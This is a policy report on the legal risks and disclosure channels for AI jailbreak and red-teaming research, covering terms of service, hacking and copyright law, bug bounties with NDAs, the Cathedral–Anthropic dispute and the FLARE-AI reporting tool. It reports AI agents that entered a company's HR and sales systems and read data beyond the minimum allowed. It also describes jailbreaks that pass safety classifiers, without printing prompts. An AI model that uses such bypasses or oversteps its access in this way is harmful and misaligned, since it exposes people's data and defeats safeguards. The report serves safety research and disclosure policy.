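| Compromising computers or networks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compromising critical infrastructure | Yes | No | No | No | No |
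| Categories covered, out of 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

A "no" means only that the terms have no specific clause. All five companies also forbid illegal activity. Specific clauses still matter, because someone who checks whether a model will help design a weapon may breach Anthropic's terms twice, once by asking and once by getting past the refusal.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research into breaching guardrails, "red-teaming or not". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Their conclusion seems right for people who act on their own, but it is too broad for those who have the developer's permission.

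Other terms leave researchers unsure what is allowed. OpenAI barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting that approval. A university group that studies jailbreaks with a defence ministry grant can't tell whether the clause covers its work. Google spread its rules over several documents, so it is hard to know which apply to Gemini. Companies also revise their terms at irregular intervals, so a project that complies when it starts may not comply when it ends. Under the companies' terms, disputes with xAI go to Texas and disputes with DeepSeek go to Hangzhou.

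The comparison covers the wording of the terms, not their enforcement, and Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers about how the terms affect them. It also concerns services with accounts, so it doesn't describe the position of someone who runs an open-weight model at home. That person has no account to lose, and the only terms that apply are those of the model's licence.

For everyone else, losing the account is the most likely penalty. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, states that AI companies often block safety research through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. A suspension can end a study halfway and stop the researcher from checking whether a fix works. Companies can also suspend researchers by mistake, because a monitoring system cannot distinguish a researcher who sends a thousand harmful prompts from an attacker who does the same.

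A developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show a loss, and embarrassment over an accurate finding is a poor basis for claiming one. In the best-known lawsuit over bypassed safeguards, filed in December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get round the safeguards on its OpenAI-based image service. Because the credentials were stolen, the case is a weak guide to how a court would treat a researcher with a legitimate account. However, Microsoft relied on the two federal laws that worry researchers most, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

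### What US law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason.

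This reading helps the ordinary jailbreaker, because someone with an account is allowed to send prompts to the model, and a jailbreak goes into the same box as any other prompt. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, and a developer could argue that a safety classifier is a technical barrier. Testing prompt injection is riskier. A researcher who makes a stranger's AI assistant reveal the stranger's emails has done something very close to ordinary hacking, so it is much safer to attack only one's own accounts.

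In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, uses essentially the same definition. The department's policy does not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges under state computer crime laws, or companies from suing.

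The department's policy may also miss much AI research. A prompt injection that steals files is plainly a security flaw, but it is less clear that the term covers a chatbot that gives racist advice or can be prompted to explain a poison. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in January 2026 that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applies to AI systems and was still waiting for further guidance.

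Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including computer programs. The record companies relied on this section in their complaint about youtube-dl. The section also bans distributing circumvention tools, so publishing code carries a risk that describing a method in general terms does not. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for circumvention, but not for distributing tools. One exemption covers good-faith security research.

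In the 2024 round, supporters of AI research asked for another exemption to cover red teaming for bias and other harmful output as well as security flaws. HackerOne lists the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee among those who wanted the Copyright Office to extend protection to AI safety. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the office's advice. The office agreed that the research was valuable but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from developers' control over their own services, not from section 1201. It also doubted that some common ways of testing a model with prompts involve circumvention.

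The refusal therefore harmed researchers less than it might seem. If sending a prompt is not circumvention, they don't need an exemption for it, and an exemption would not have stopped platforms from closing their accounts. The office's view does not bind a court, though, and people who extract a model's hidden components or break encryption are in a weaker legal position than people who type prompts. The 2024 exemptions run until October 2027, when the results of the next round are due to take effect.

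### Safe harbours and who offers them

Because the law leaves developers free to ban or sue researchers, most proposals ask developers to promise not to. Shayne Longpre, the first author of the *FLARE-AI* study, and a large group of colleagues made the best-known proposal in March 2024. Under its legal safe harbour, a developer agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under its technical safe harbour, the developer agrees not to suspend their accounts for that work.

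Stanford HAI reports that a review of seven leading developers found that none protected outside research comprehensively. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre argued that the fear of losing an account, or a future job at one of these companies, most affects people outside elite institutions. Developers give explicit permission only through selective access programmes. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, for example, vets applicants to its network of outside testers, decides which of them gets each job, and may need some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

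The technical safe harbour is harder to provide, because a researcher and a criminal may send identical prompts. If a developer never suspended anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would claim that too. The 2024 proposal suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, and that developers should explain suspensions and hear appeals. Vetting makes false claims harder, but it favours people with an institution behind them, the imbalance Longpre complained of. A quick appeal seems to protect independent researchers better, because they would at least get their accounts back.

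Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, took the idea to US policymakers. They pointed out that Congress encourages bug bounties and protections for security researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety researchers. Davidson and colleagues propose a more modest step, a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. The addendum would settle many of the doubts about the terms' wording, but developers would have to agree to it.

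In January 2026, HackerOne introduced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which organisations that use its services can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research. Adopters promise not to take legal action over this research and give it a limited exemption from any of their terms that would interfere with it. They also commit to supporting researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

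The statement covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and only one company has adopted the statement, it does not bind the other two. Adoption also does not expand the list of systems that a company opens for testing. HackerOne's launch announcement does not mention account bans. The exemption from the terms should make a ban harder to justify, but it does not guarantee that a researcher's account will stay open.

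It is hard to name a leading AI developer that has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but the May 2026 record of the bounty's rules has an empty field for the AI safe harbour. The field for HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, is also empty. Anthropic had adopted that older safe harbour for an earlier disclosure programme, which closed the same month, according to the programme's record (Anthropic, 2026). An empty field does not prove that Anthropic declined, and the bounty has its own safe harbour.

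That safe harbour is narrower. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose flaws in good faith under its rules, but it judges good faith "in our sole determination". The bounty also puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to email them instead, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who was looking for one. (A separate Anthropic programme pays for jailbreaks, but Anthropic requires participants to sign an NDA.)

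### China, Britain and the European Union

US law mostly leaves the timing of publication to researchers and companies, but China has restricted it since September 2021 under its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish before the company has a fix, unless they first assess the need with the company and notify the authorities. They also may not release tools made for malicious exploitation or give unpublished details to any organisation or person abroad except the product's maker.

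Under Chinese law, a researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American company's software can tell that company, but not the CERT Coordination Center, which might warn others with the same problem. The Chinese government learns of flaws before most users can protect themselves, and critics fear that its spies could use them. In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to the software's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

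The regulation predates ChatGPT and covers flaws in "network products". A prompt injection in an AI app could count as such a flaw. A jailbreak is less certain to count, because the software may be working as its programmers wrote it. A cautious researcher in China would probably assume that the regulation covers jailbreaks too.

People outside China can avoid some of these limits. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that foreign researchers can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the company's cooperation, through an independent body that issues identification numbers for flaws. Mosk also found no sign that China had tightened limits on disclosure after April 2026, when Anthropic gave some American companies an AI model for finding flaws. Chinese companies published more flaws in their own products than before, and the share that independent bodies published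 did not change.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. It also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, which is a risk for anyone who publishes a proof of concept. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws. Until Parliament passes one, researchers in Britain depend on the system owner's permission and on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

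In the European Union, protection for researchers depends largely on the country. Belgium offers the strongest protection. Since 2023, it has let people look for security flaws without the owner's consent if they do no more than necessary, report quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's agreement. Because this safe harbour is set in law, companies can't withdraw it.

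Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has required manufacturers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The deadline is shorter than China's, but the duty is much narrower because China requires reports of every flaw. The EU duty does not stop researchers from publishing. It probably does not cover a jailbreak of a chatbot that people use only through a website, since the law mainly covers products that companies sell or supply, not stand-alone online services.

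The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to Longpre's proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing the results. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter, and Meta has refused. The promise not to retaliate technically rules out account bans, which HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention. But it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted, so it doesn't protect a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by chance.

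### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether Cathedral's test of Anthropic's systems had followed the rules. The dispute was over the kind of good-faith clause that many AI researchers also depend on. Cathedral used AI agents to do the hacking, but the case involved no jailbreak or other attack on a model.

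Cathedral says its agents found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral says it accessed the absolute minimum of data, in line with best practice. It reported the findings through Anthropic's testing programme and told the makers of the software, but did not name them in public.

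Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The systems held some customers' contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty's rules, and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

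Neither side has published enough to settle this, but Anthropic's rules as of May 2026 illustrate the disagreement. Under them, researchers must do no more than is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, and must avoid reading communications or other data except by accident. Reading salary details and Slack messages would be hard to reconcile with those rules, though the agents may only have shown that they could open them. But if testers stop before opening any data, a company may dismiss the flaw as theoretical, as Schneier complained that software companies did. AI agents make the limit harder to observe, because an agent searching for a way in may open hundreds of files before a person reviews its work, and the rules do not specify whether that counts as an accident.

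The rules also presume good faith only if the researcher is testing for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral had wanted to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. Cathedral also sells AI security tools, and three federal agencies have recently hired it. A reading strict enough to count publicity or business interests as a second purpose would also disqualify most professional researchers, who hope a good finding will bring them customers or a reputation, so it can't be a sensible test of good faith.

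It was unclear whether researchers were allowed to test the third-party software at all. The policy that Anthropic closed in May 2026 expressly excluded systems belonging to its service providers. The general rules of the bounty that replaced it do not state this exclusion, although the bounty's separate list of systems may still omit them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) was still on the company's website in July 2026 and opens with the same wording as the closed policy, so researchers may have had two versions to choose between.

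Even clear permission from Anthropic would not have bound the software's makers. In its bounty program, GitHub warns researchers that it cannot promise anything on behalf of third parties, and it passes details of a report to an affected company only after that company has agreed not to take legal action. Anthropic's May 2026 rules have no equivalent and let the company share a report with third parties as needed.

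Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though every company struggles with this. His assessment supports the value of the finding but doesn't rebut the charge that Cathedral broke the rules, because a researcher can find something important and still read more than necessary.

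Under Anthropic's rules, Anthropic itself would decide whether Cathedral kept its protection from legal action, despite having just been embarrassed. HackerOne's standard would have the two sides seek agreement and, if that failed, look to common practice among security researchers. Anthropic has made its accusations in public but is not reported to have sued. Cathedral, which had raised $160 million from investors, could probably have afforded a lawsuit, but most people who test AI systems could not. A public accusation of bad faith from a leading AI developer might be enough to end their work.

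## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

Many AI companies have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, and those that accept reports often attach conditions. The two programmes that pay most for jailbreaks require an NDA, and one of them forbids participants to discuss a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it.

### How many companies accept reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Yangheran Piao, Daniel Woods and Jingjie Li of the University of Edinburgh counted reporting channels at 264 companies, from developers of large models to makers of coding assistants and data analysis platforms. They found the companies in lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research company, keeps in nine categories. They merged duplicates and left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty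 platforms, the web and security.txt, a file in which a website can list its security contacts.

They found no channel of any kind at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36%. That figure overstates the problem for someone who has jailbroken a major chatbot, because only 8% of the companies that develop models had no channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had none. The lack of a channel also matters for products built on another company's model, because someone who jailbreaks one may not know which developer to contact instead.

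The other 168 companies had at least a contact address. Piao and colleagues searched these companies' documents for AI-related terms and found that 48 companies, 18% of the full sample, mentioned flaws in AI systems. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. Two of the researchers first coded the same 100 passages separately, and their agreement was high (0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

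Only 11 of the 264 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those 11 (27%) accepted them. Those three are 6% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and about 1% of all 264. With so few policies, one company changing its mind would move the study's 27% figure by nine points. Other flaws were accepted much more often. Ten of 14 policies accepted prompt injection, and nine of ten accepted model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. Companies seem readier to pay for reports of flaws that would directly harm them or their customers. However, a policy that doesn't mention jailbreaks may still cover them in practice, and the study couldn't examine private programmes.

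Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" because these companies explain how to report at least some AI flaws. Another 115 are "silent" because they accept reports but have no AI-specific terms. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", which includes 96 companies without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI. Those cases are different, since a start-up that never wrote a policy hasn't refused reports. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 that mention AI, which doesn't match the 48 reported earlier, though either figure is about a fifth of the sample.

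The study classes Google as "proactive" even though Google excludes jailbreaks. It put OpenAI in the same group because OpenAI offered a separate, unpaid reporting channel. The study describes policies as of August 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added programmes since.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic takes jailbreak reports in several places, depending on the subject, but pays for them only through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The program covers universal jailbreaks that get information about biological threats past Anthropic's safety classifiers. People apply through HackerOne, and those accepted receive free access to a test version of the latest model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which it judges with an internal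 rubric.

Participants must sign an NDA. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or anything about the questions, the classifiers or the models they test. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, even if they may not discuss it themselves.

Anyone, including people outside the programme, can report a universal jailbreak for biological threats through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Anthropic announced that it would take such reports in a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). On the reporting page, Anthropic mentions no application or NDA, but promises no payment, reply or deadline.

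Finders can report most other jailbreaks by email. The security bounty lists one address, and Anthropic's older disclosure policy lists another. The company's security.txt file leads to a form for security flaws and to the older policy, where a finder has to read through the list of exclusions to find the address. This is not hard for a professional, but it is a lot to expect of a hobbyist who has just found a jailbreak by accident.

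OpenAI (2026) has a similar paid programme for biology. In July 2026 it turned a temporary contest on GPT-5.5 into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. A jailbreak has to defeat a fixed set of biosafety tests. In the 2025 round, OpenAI (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ten biological and chemical questions answered in a fresh chat, and the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The 2026 announcement does not specify what the NDA covers.

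OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers prompt injection if the attack hijacks another person's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats what anyone could find with a search engine, and these seem reasonable to exclude. The company may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a distinct fix. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent would qualify only under that exception, unless the private programme's tests still include chemistry.

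Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that exceptional critical findings of conventional flaws can now earn more than three times OpenAI's reward for a universal jailbreak. Similarly, none of the 33 bounties in the Edinburgh study that published prices for AI flaws paid more for them than for the most severe conventional flaws.

### What the other large developers accept

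Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its reward programme, according to Longpre and colleagues. It sends reports of forbidden content, which most jailbreaks produce, to separate channels.

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, tried those channels. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they describe a thumbs-down button that produces no acknowledgement and a legal complaint form with a warning that Google may take no action. Both are for reporting a particular answer and have no room to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

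Meta also excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, excludes "model issues" from its bounty but provides an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Someone at xAI may have read the message and fixed the problem, but a finder who gets no further reply can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

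Microsoft gives researchers more guidance, including a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. Piao and colleagues recorded more AI-related changes to Microsoft's terms than to any other company's, and most of those changes were about rewards. But the table helps someone reporting a jailbreak only if Microsoft counts the jailbreak as a flaw.

### Closed for biology, open for cyberattacks

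Anthropic's newest route has very different terms. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. It has set up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock and has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

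The table compares these routes with the others that take jailbreaks.

| Route | Covers | Entry | Top reward | NDA | Right to publish | Right to tell other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | By application | $35,000 | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent, on the wording |
| Anthropic: biology form | Universal jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
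| Anthropic: cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
| OpenAI: biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | By application | $50,000 | Yes | No, under the 2025 terms | Unclear |
| Google: in-product reports | Individual answers | Any user | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI: email | "Model issues" | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |

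Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure, and that the severity of the risk doesn't explain the difference. The timing supports them. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted the export controls that a cyber jailbreak had prompted, when the company badly needed to show that it could handle reports of such jailbreaks.

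There are also reasons to be stricter about biology. In explaining Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from public reports of software flaws. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker can also patch it, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen. The questions in the biology programme are themselves sensitive, and they are designed so that a successful answer is dangerous.

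There is a good case for keeping prompts and answers private under Anthropic's biology NDA, but it doesn't explain why the NDA also bars a participant from revealing, a year after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long Anthropic took to block it. Payment doesn't explain this either, because Anthropic's security bounty pays researchers and still lets them publish once the company confirms in writing. Anthropic sets deadlines for publishing the flaws it finds in other companies' software, but its biology NDA has no stated end.

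The NDAs cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works on several models. Suppose a researcher who has joined both biology programmes finds a phrasing that works on Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic forbids disclosure "outside of the Program", and OpenAI's 2025 terms would also make the finding confidential, so telling either company could breach the agreement with the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous. Anthropic has much clearer rules for ordinary security flaws. Under its bounty, it promises never to restrict reports to other companies, and in its older policy it asks finders to send a report to each company affected. The researcher with the jailbreak could ask both developers for written consent. Someone who hasn't yet signed an NDA could instead tell every affected company before signing, though they might have to give up a reward.

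### The case against the current terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue more broadly that reporting channels for jailbreaks are missing, that NDAs indefinitely silence the people who find jailbreaks, and that developers grade the severity of their own failures.

They overstate the lack of channels slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a dangerous jailbreak safely and directly to developers. Anthropic's open form provides a safe, direct way to do this for biological threats. The criticism fits the other developers better, though even Anthropic doesn't guarantee outsiders an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they had to contact people they knew inside the companies to get attention for their findings, which most people who find jailbreaks can't do.

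The complaint about NDAs is the most persuasive. If participants can't disclose what they found, policymakers and the public can't learn how many universal jailbreaks the programmes find or how quickly developers respond. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some users of the forum Hacker News objected to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest on the same grounds, and one wrote that an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many capable people stay away, but the developers' own figures wouldn't either, since they don't include people who never apply.

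Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a fairly modest remedy. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but the finder could describe the work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. The NDAs would also include exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies. The two sides therefore largely agree that a working biological jailbreak should stay private, but they disagree about whether the finder should be allowed to disclose that it exists.

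As for grading, a developer that accepts a report as serious may have to pay for it and admit that its safeguards failed, so it has a reason to mark the report down. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release and knows people at others, and Gleave reports that they still dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for fixes. Testers have an interest too, because a severe finding makes their work look more valuable. That strengthens the case for an outside judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply, and ideally to let an independent specialist hear appeals. (How to score a jailbreak is a separate dispute.)

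They also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill. The company's initial support shows that it cares about liability, but not that any developer ignored a report for that reason. OpenAI and Anthropic also create such a record whenever they accept a jailbreak through a bounty.

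They ask for bounty programmes that run all year instead of for a month or two, and that cover more kinds of harm. The first request was already partly met when they published in August 2026, because both biology bounties were permanent by then.

### Why developers restrict or exclude reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder should not publish before the developer has had time to respond. What justifies secrecy after that is a harder question. Anthropic says only that the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality and that limiting entry to invited researchers lets the company give timely feedback.

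There are better arguments for the NDA. Publishing a "resolved" jailbreak could give attackers a head start on a reworded version, and details of the classifiers would help them too. If the test questions leaked, people could look for tricks that work only on those questions, and the bounty would no longer measure what it is supposed to. Other companies' models may also still be vulnerable, but that is a reason to let the finder warn those companies, which the NDA appears to prevent.

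A paid reporting channel that requires secrecy may also be better than no channel. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, someone malicious who finds one might sell it on the black market. This is a strong reason to offer a bounty but a weaker reason to require an NDA, which binds only people willing to sign one.

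Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's several reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense when the concern is exposing one user's data to another, but not when a jailbreak helps its user make a weapon.

Google is probably right that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, but a partial fix can still be useful. Google has also argued that the problem needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a developer has seen a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 partly supports them. The company trained a classifier against the reported technique in under three weeks, although the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

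A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one flaw. If a bounty paid for every jailbreak, someone could submit fifty rewordings of the same trick and ask for fifty rewards. Meta also objects that such results "cannot consistently be reproduced". A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce both problems by choosing a narrow subject, fixing the questions and paying mainly for universal jailbreaks.

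Other developers could make a similar distinction, as Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does in its disclosure policy. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks, and severe weaknesses in safeguards against biological or cyber misuse, much like security flaws and gives the developer advance notice. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Under such a rule, Google could accept the most serious jailbreaks and keep excluding rude answers and one-off tricks.

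### When a flaw affects several companies

Even a good bounty covers only one company's products. In spring 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried to handle two jailbreaks the way it handles software flaws. Each worked on several chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC published the result as *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

One jailbreak worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other worked on all of them except Meta's. The centre notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, outlining the methods without printing the prompts. Most of the companies had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17. The notice gives no reason for the later dates. It lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service, but its record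 of companies notified does not include Microsoft.

The notice does not make clear what the companies did. According to its main text, "various affected vendors" made statements and changed their services, but the company-by-company record contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The record marks DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, while the main text lists it as affected. The entries for the other six companies read "unknown".

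The exercise still informed seven companies of the problem through one coordinator and told the public that it existed, which no developer's bounty is set up to do. CERT/CC can set a publication date, but it can't make a company respond. It judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, so the case doesn't show how well the process would handle one that gave real help to someone building a weapon.

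### One report through FLARE-AI

Many people who find jailbreaks never report them to CERT/CC, because AI researchers are less likely than security specialists to have heard of it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standardised reports to every affected party. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, standardises and delivers reports without requiring a new institution.

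The existing forms show why such a tool might help. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems and found that the number of fields ranged from seven, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on one run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients considered it critical to know whether a finder had published or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms.

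Suppose a teacher finds that a phrasing that jailbreaks the school's homework tutor also makes the commercial model underneath and a second company's chatbot explain how to make a poison. To report this, the teacher opens FLARE-AI, which has eight steps.

The first step is three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The teacher answers no, yes and no. A yes to the last question would have stopped the submission and brought up guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. With the teacher's answers, the tool treats the case as a vulnerability report and leaves out questions meant for incidents that have already happened.

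In the second step, the teacher gives contact details or remains anonymous, and identifies the affected systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, as well as its name, because the same model may behave differently on its own website and inside another company's product. The teacher therefore lists the tutor, the model it runs on and the second chatbot separately.

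In the middle steps, the teacher describes the flaw, and the tool shows the usage policies of the chosen systems to help identify which rule the answers broke. The teacher then enters the type of harm, who might suffer it, and how serious and widespread the problem is. Because someone could misuse the flaw, the report also covers what access an attacker would need. The teacher can add instructions for reproducing the result, attach evidence and state any plans to publish. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory, so a hurried user can send a much shorter report, although a developer may then have to write back for the details.

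In the last step, FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that both people and software can read. The teacher can download the file, in which case the tool keeps no copy. Otherwise, the tool suggests recipients based on the systems involved and the type of flaw. Here, they would probably be the tutor's maker, the two model developers and CERT/CC. FLARE-AI can also send reports to public incident databases. Sharing a working jailbreak this way needs care, and the design gives those databases only the public information, while developers receive the full technical details. The teacher chooses who gets the report, and FLARE-AI delivers it by email or directly into the recipients' systems.

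Recipients still decide how to respond, and a developer that excludes jailbreaks can ignore this report as easily as any other. FLARE-AI doesn't pay the teacher or impose a deadline, and it can't release someone from an NDA. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions by having security researchers report real flaws they had found before, then fixed the parts that confused the researchers. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

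### Sharing between developers and a proposed clearinghouse

Developers can also warn one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) also calls for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that legal uncertainty still prevents some sharing.

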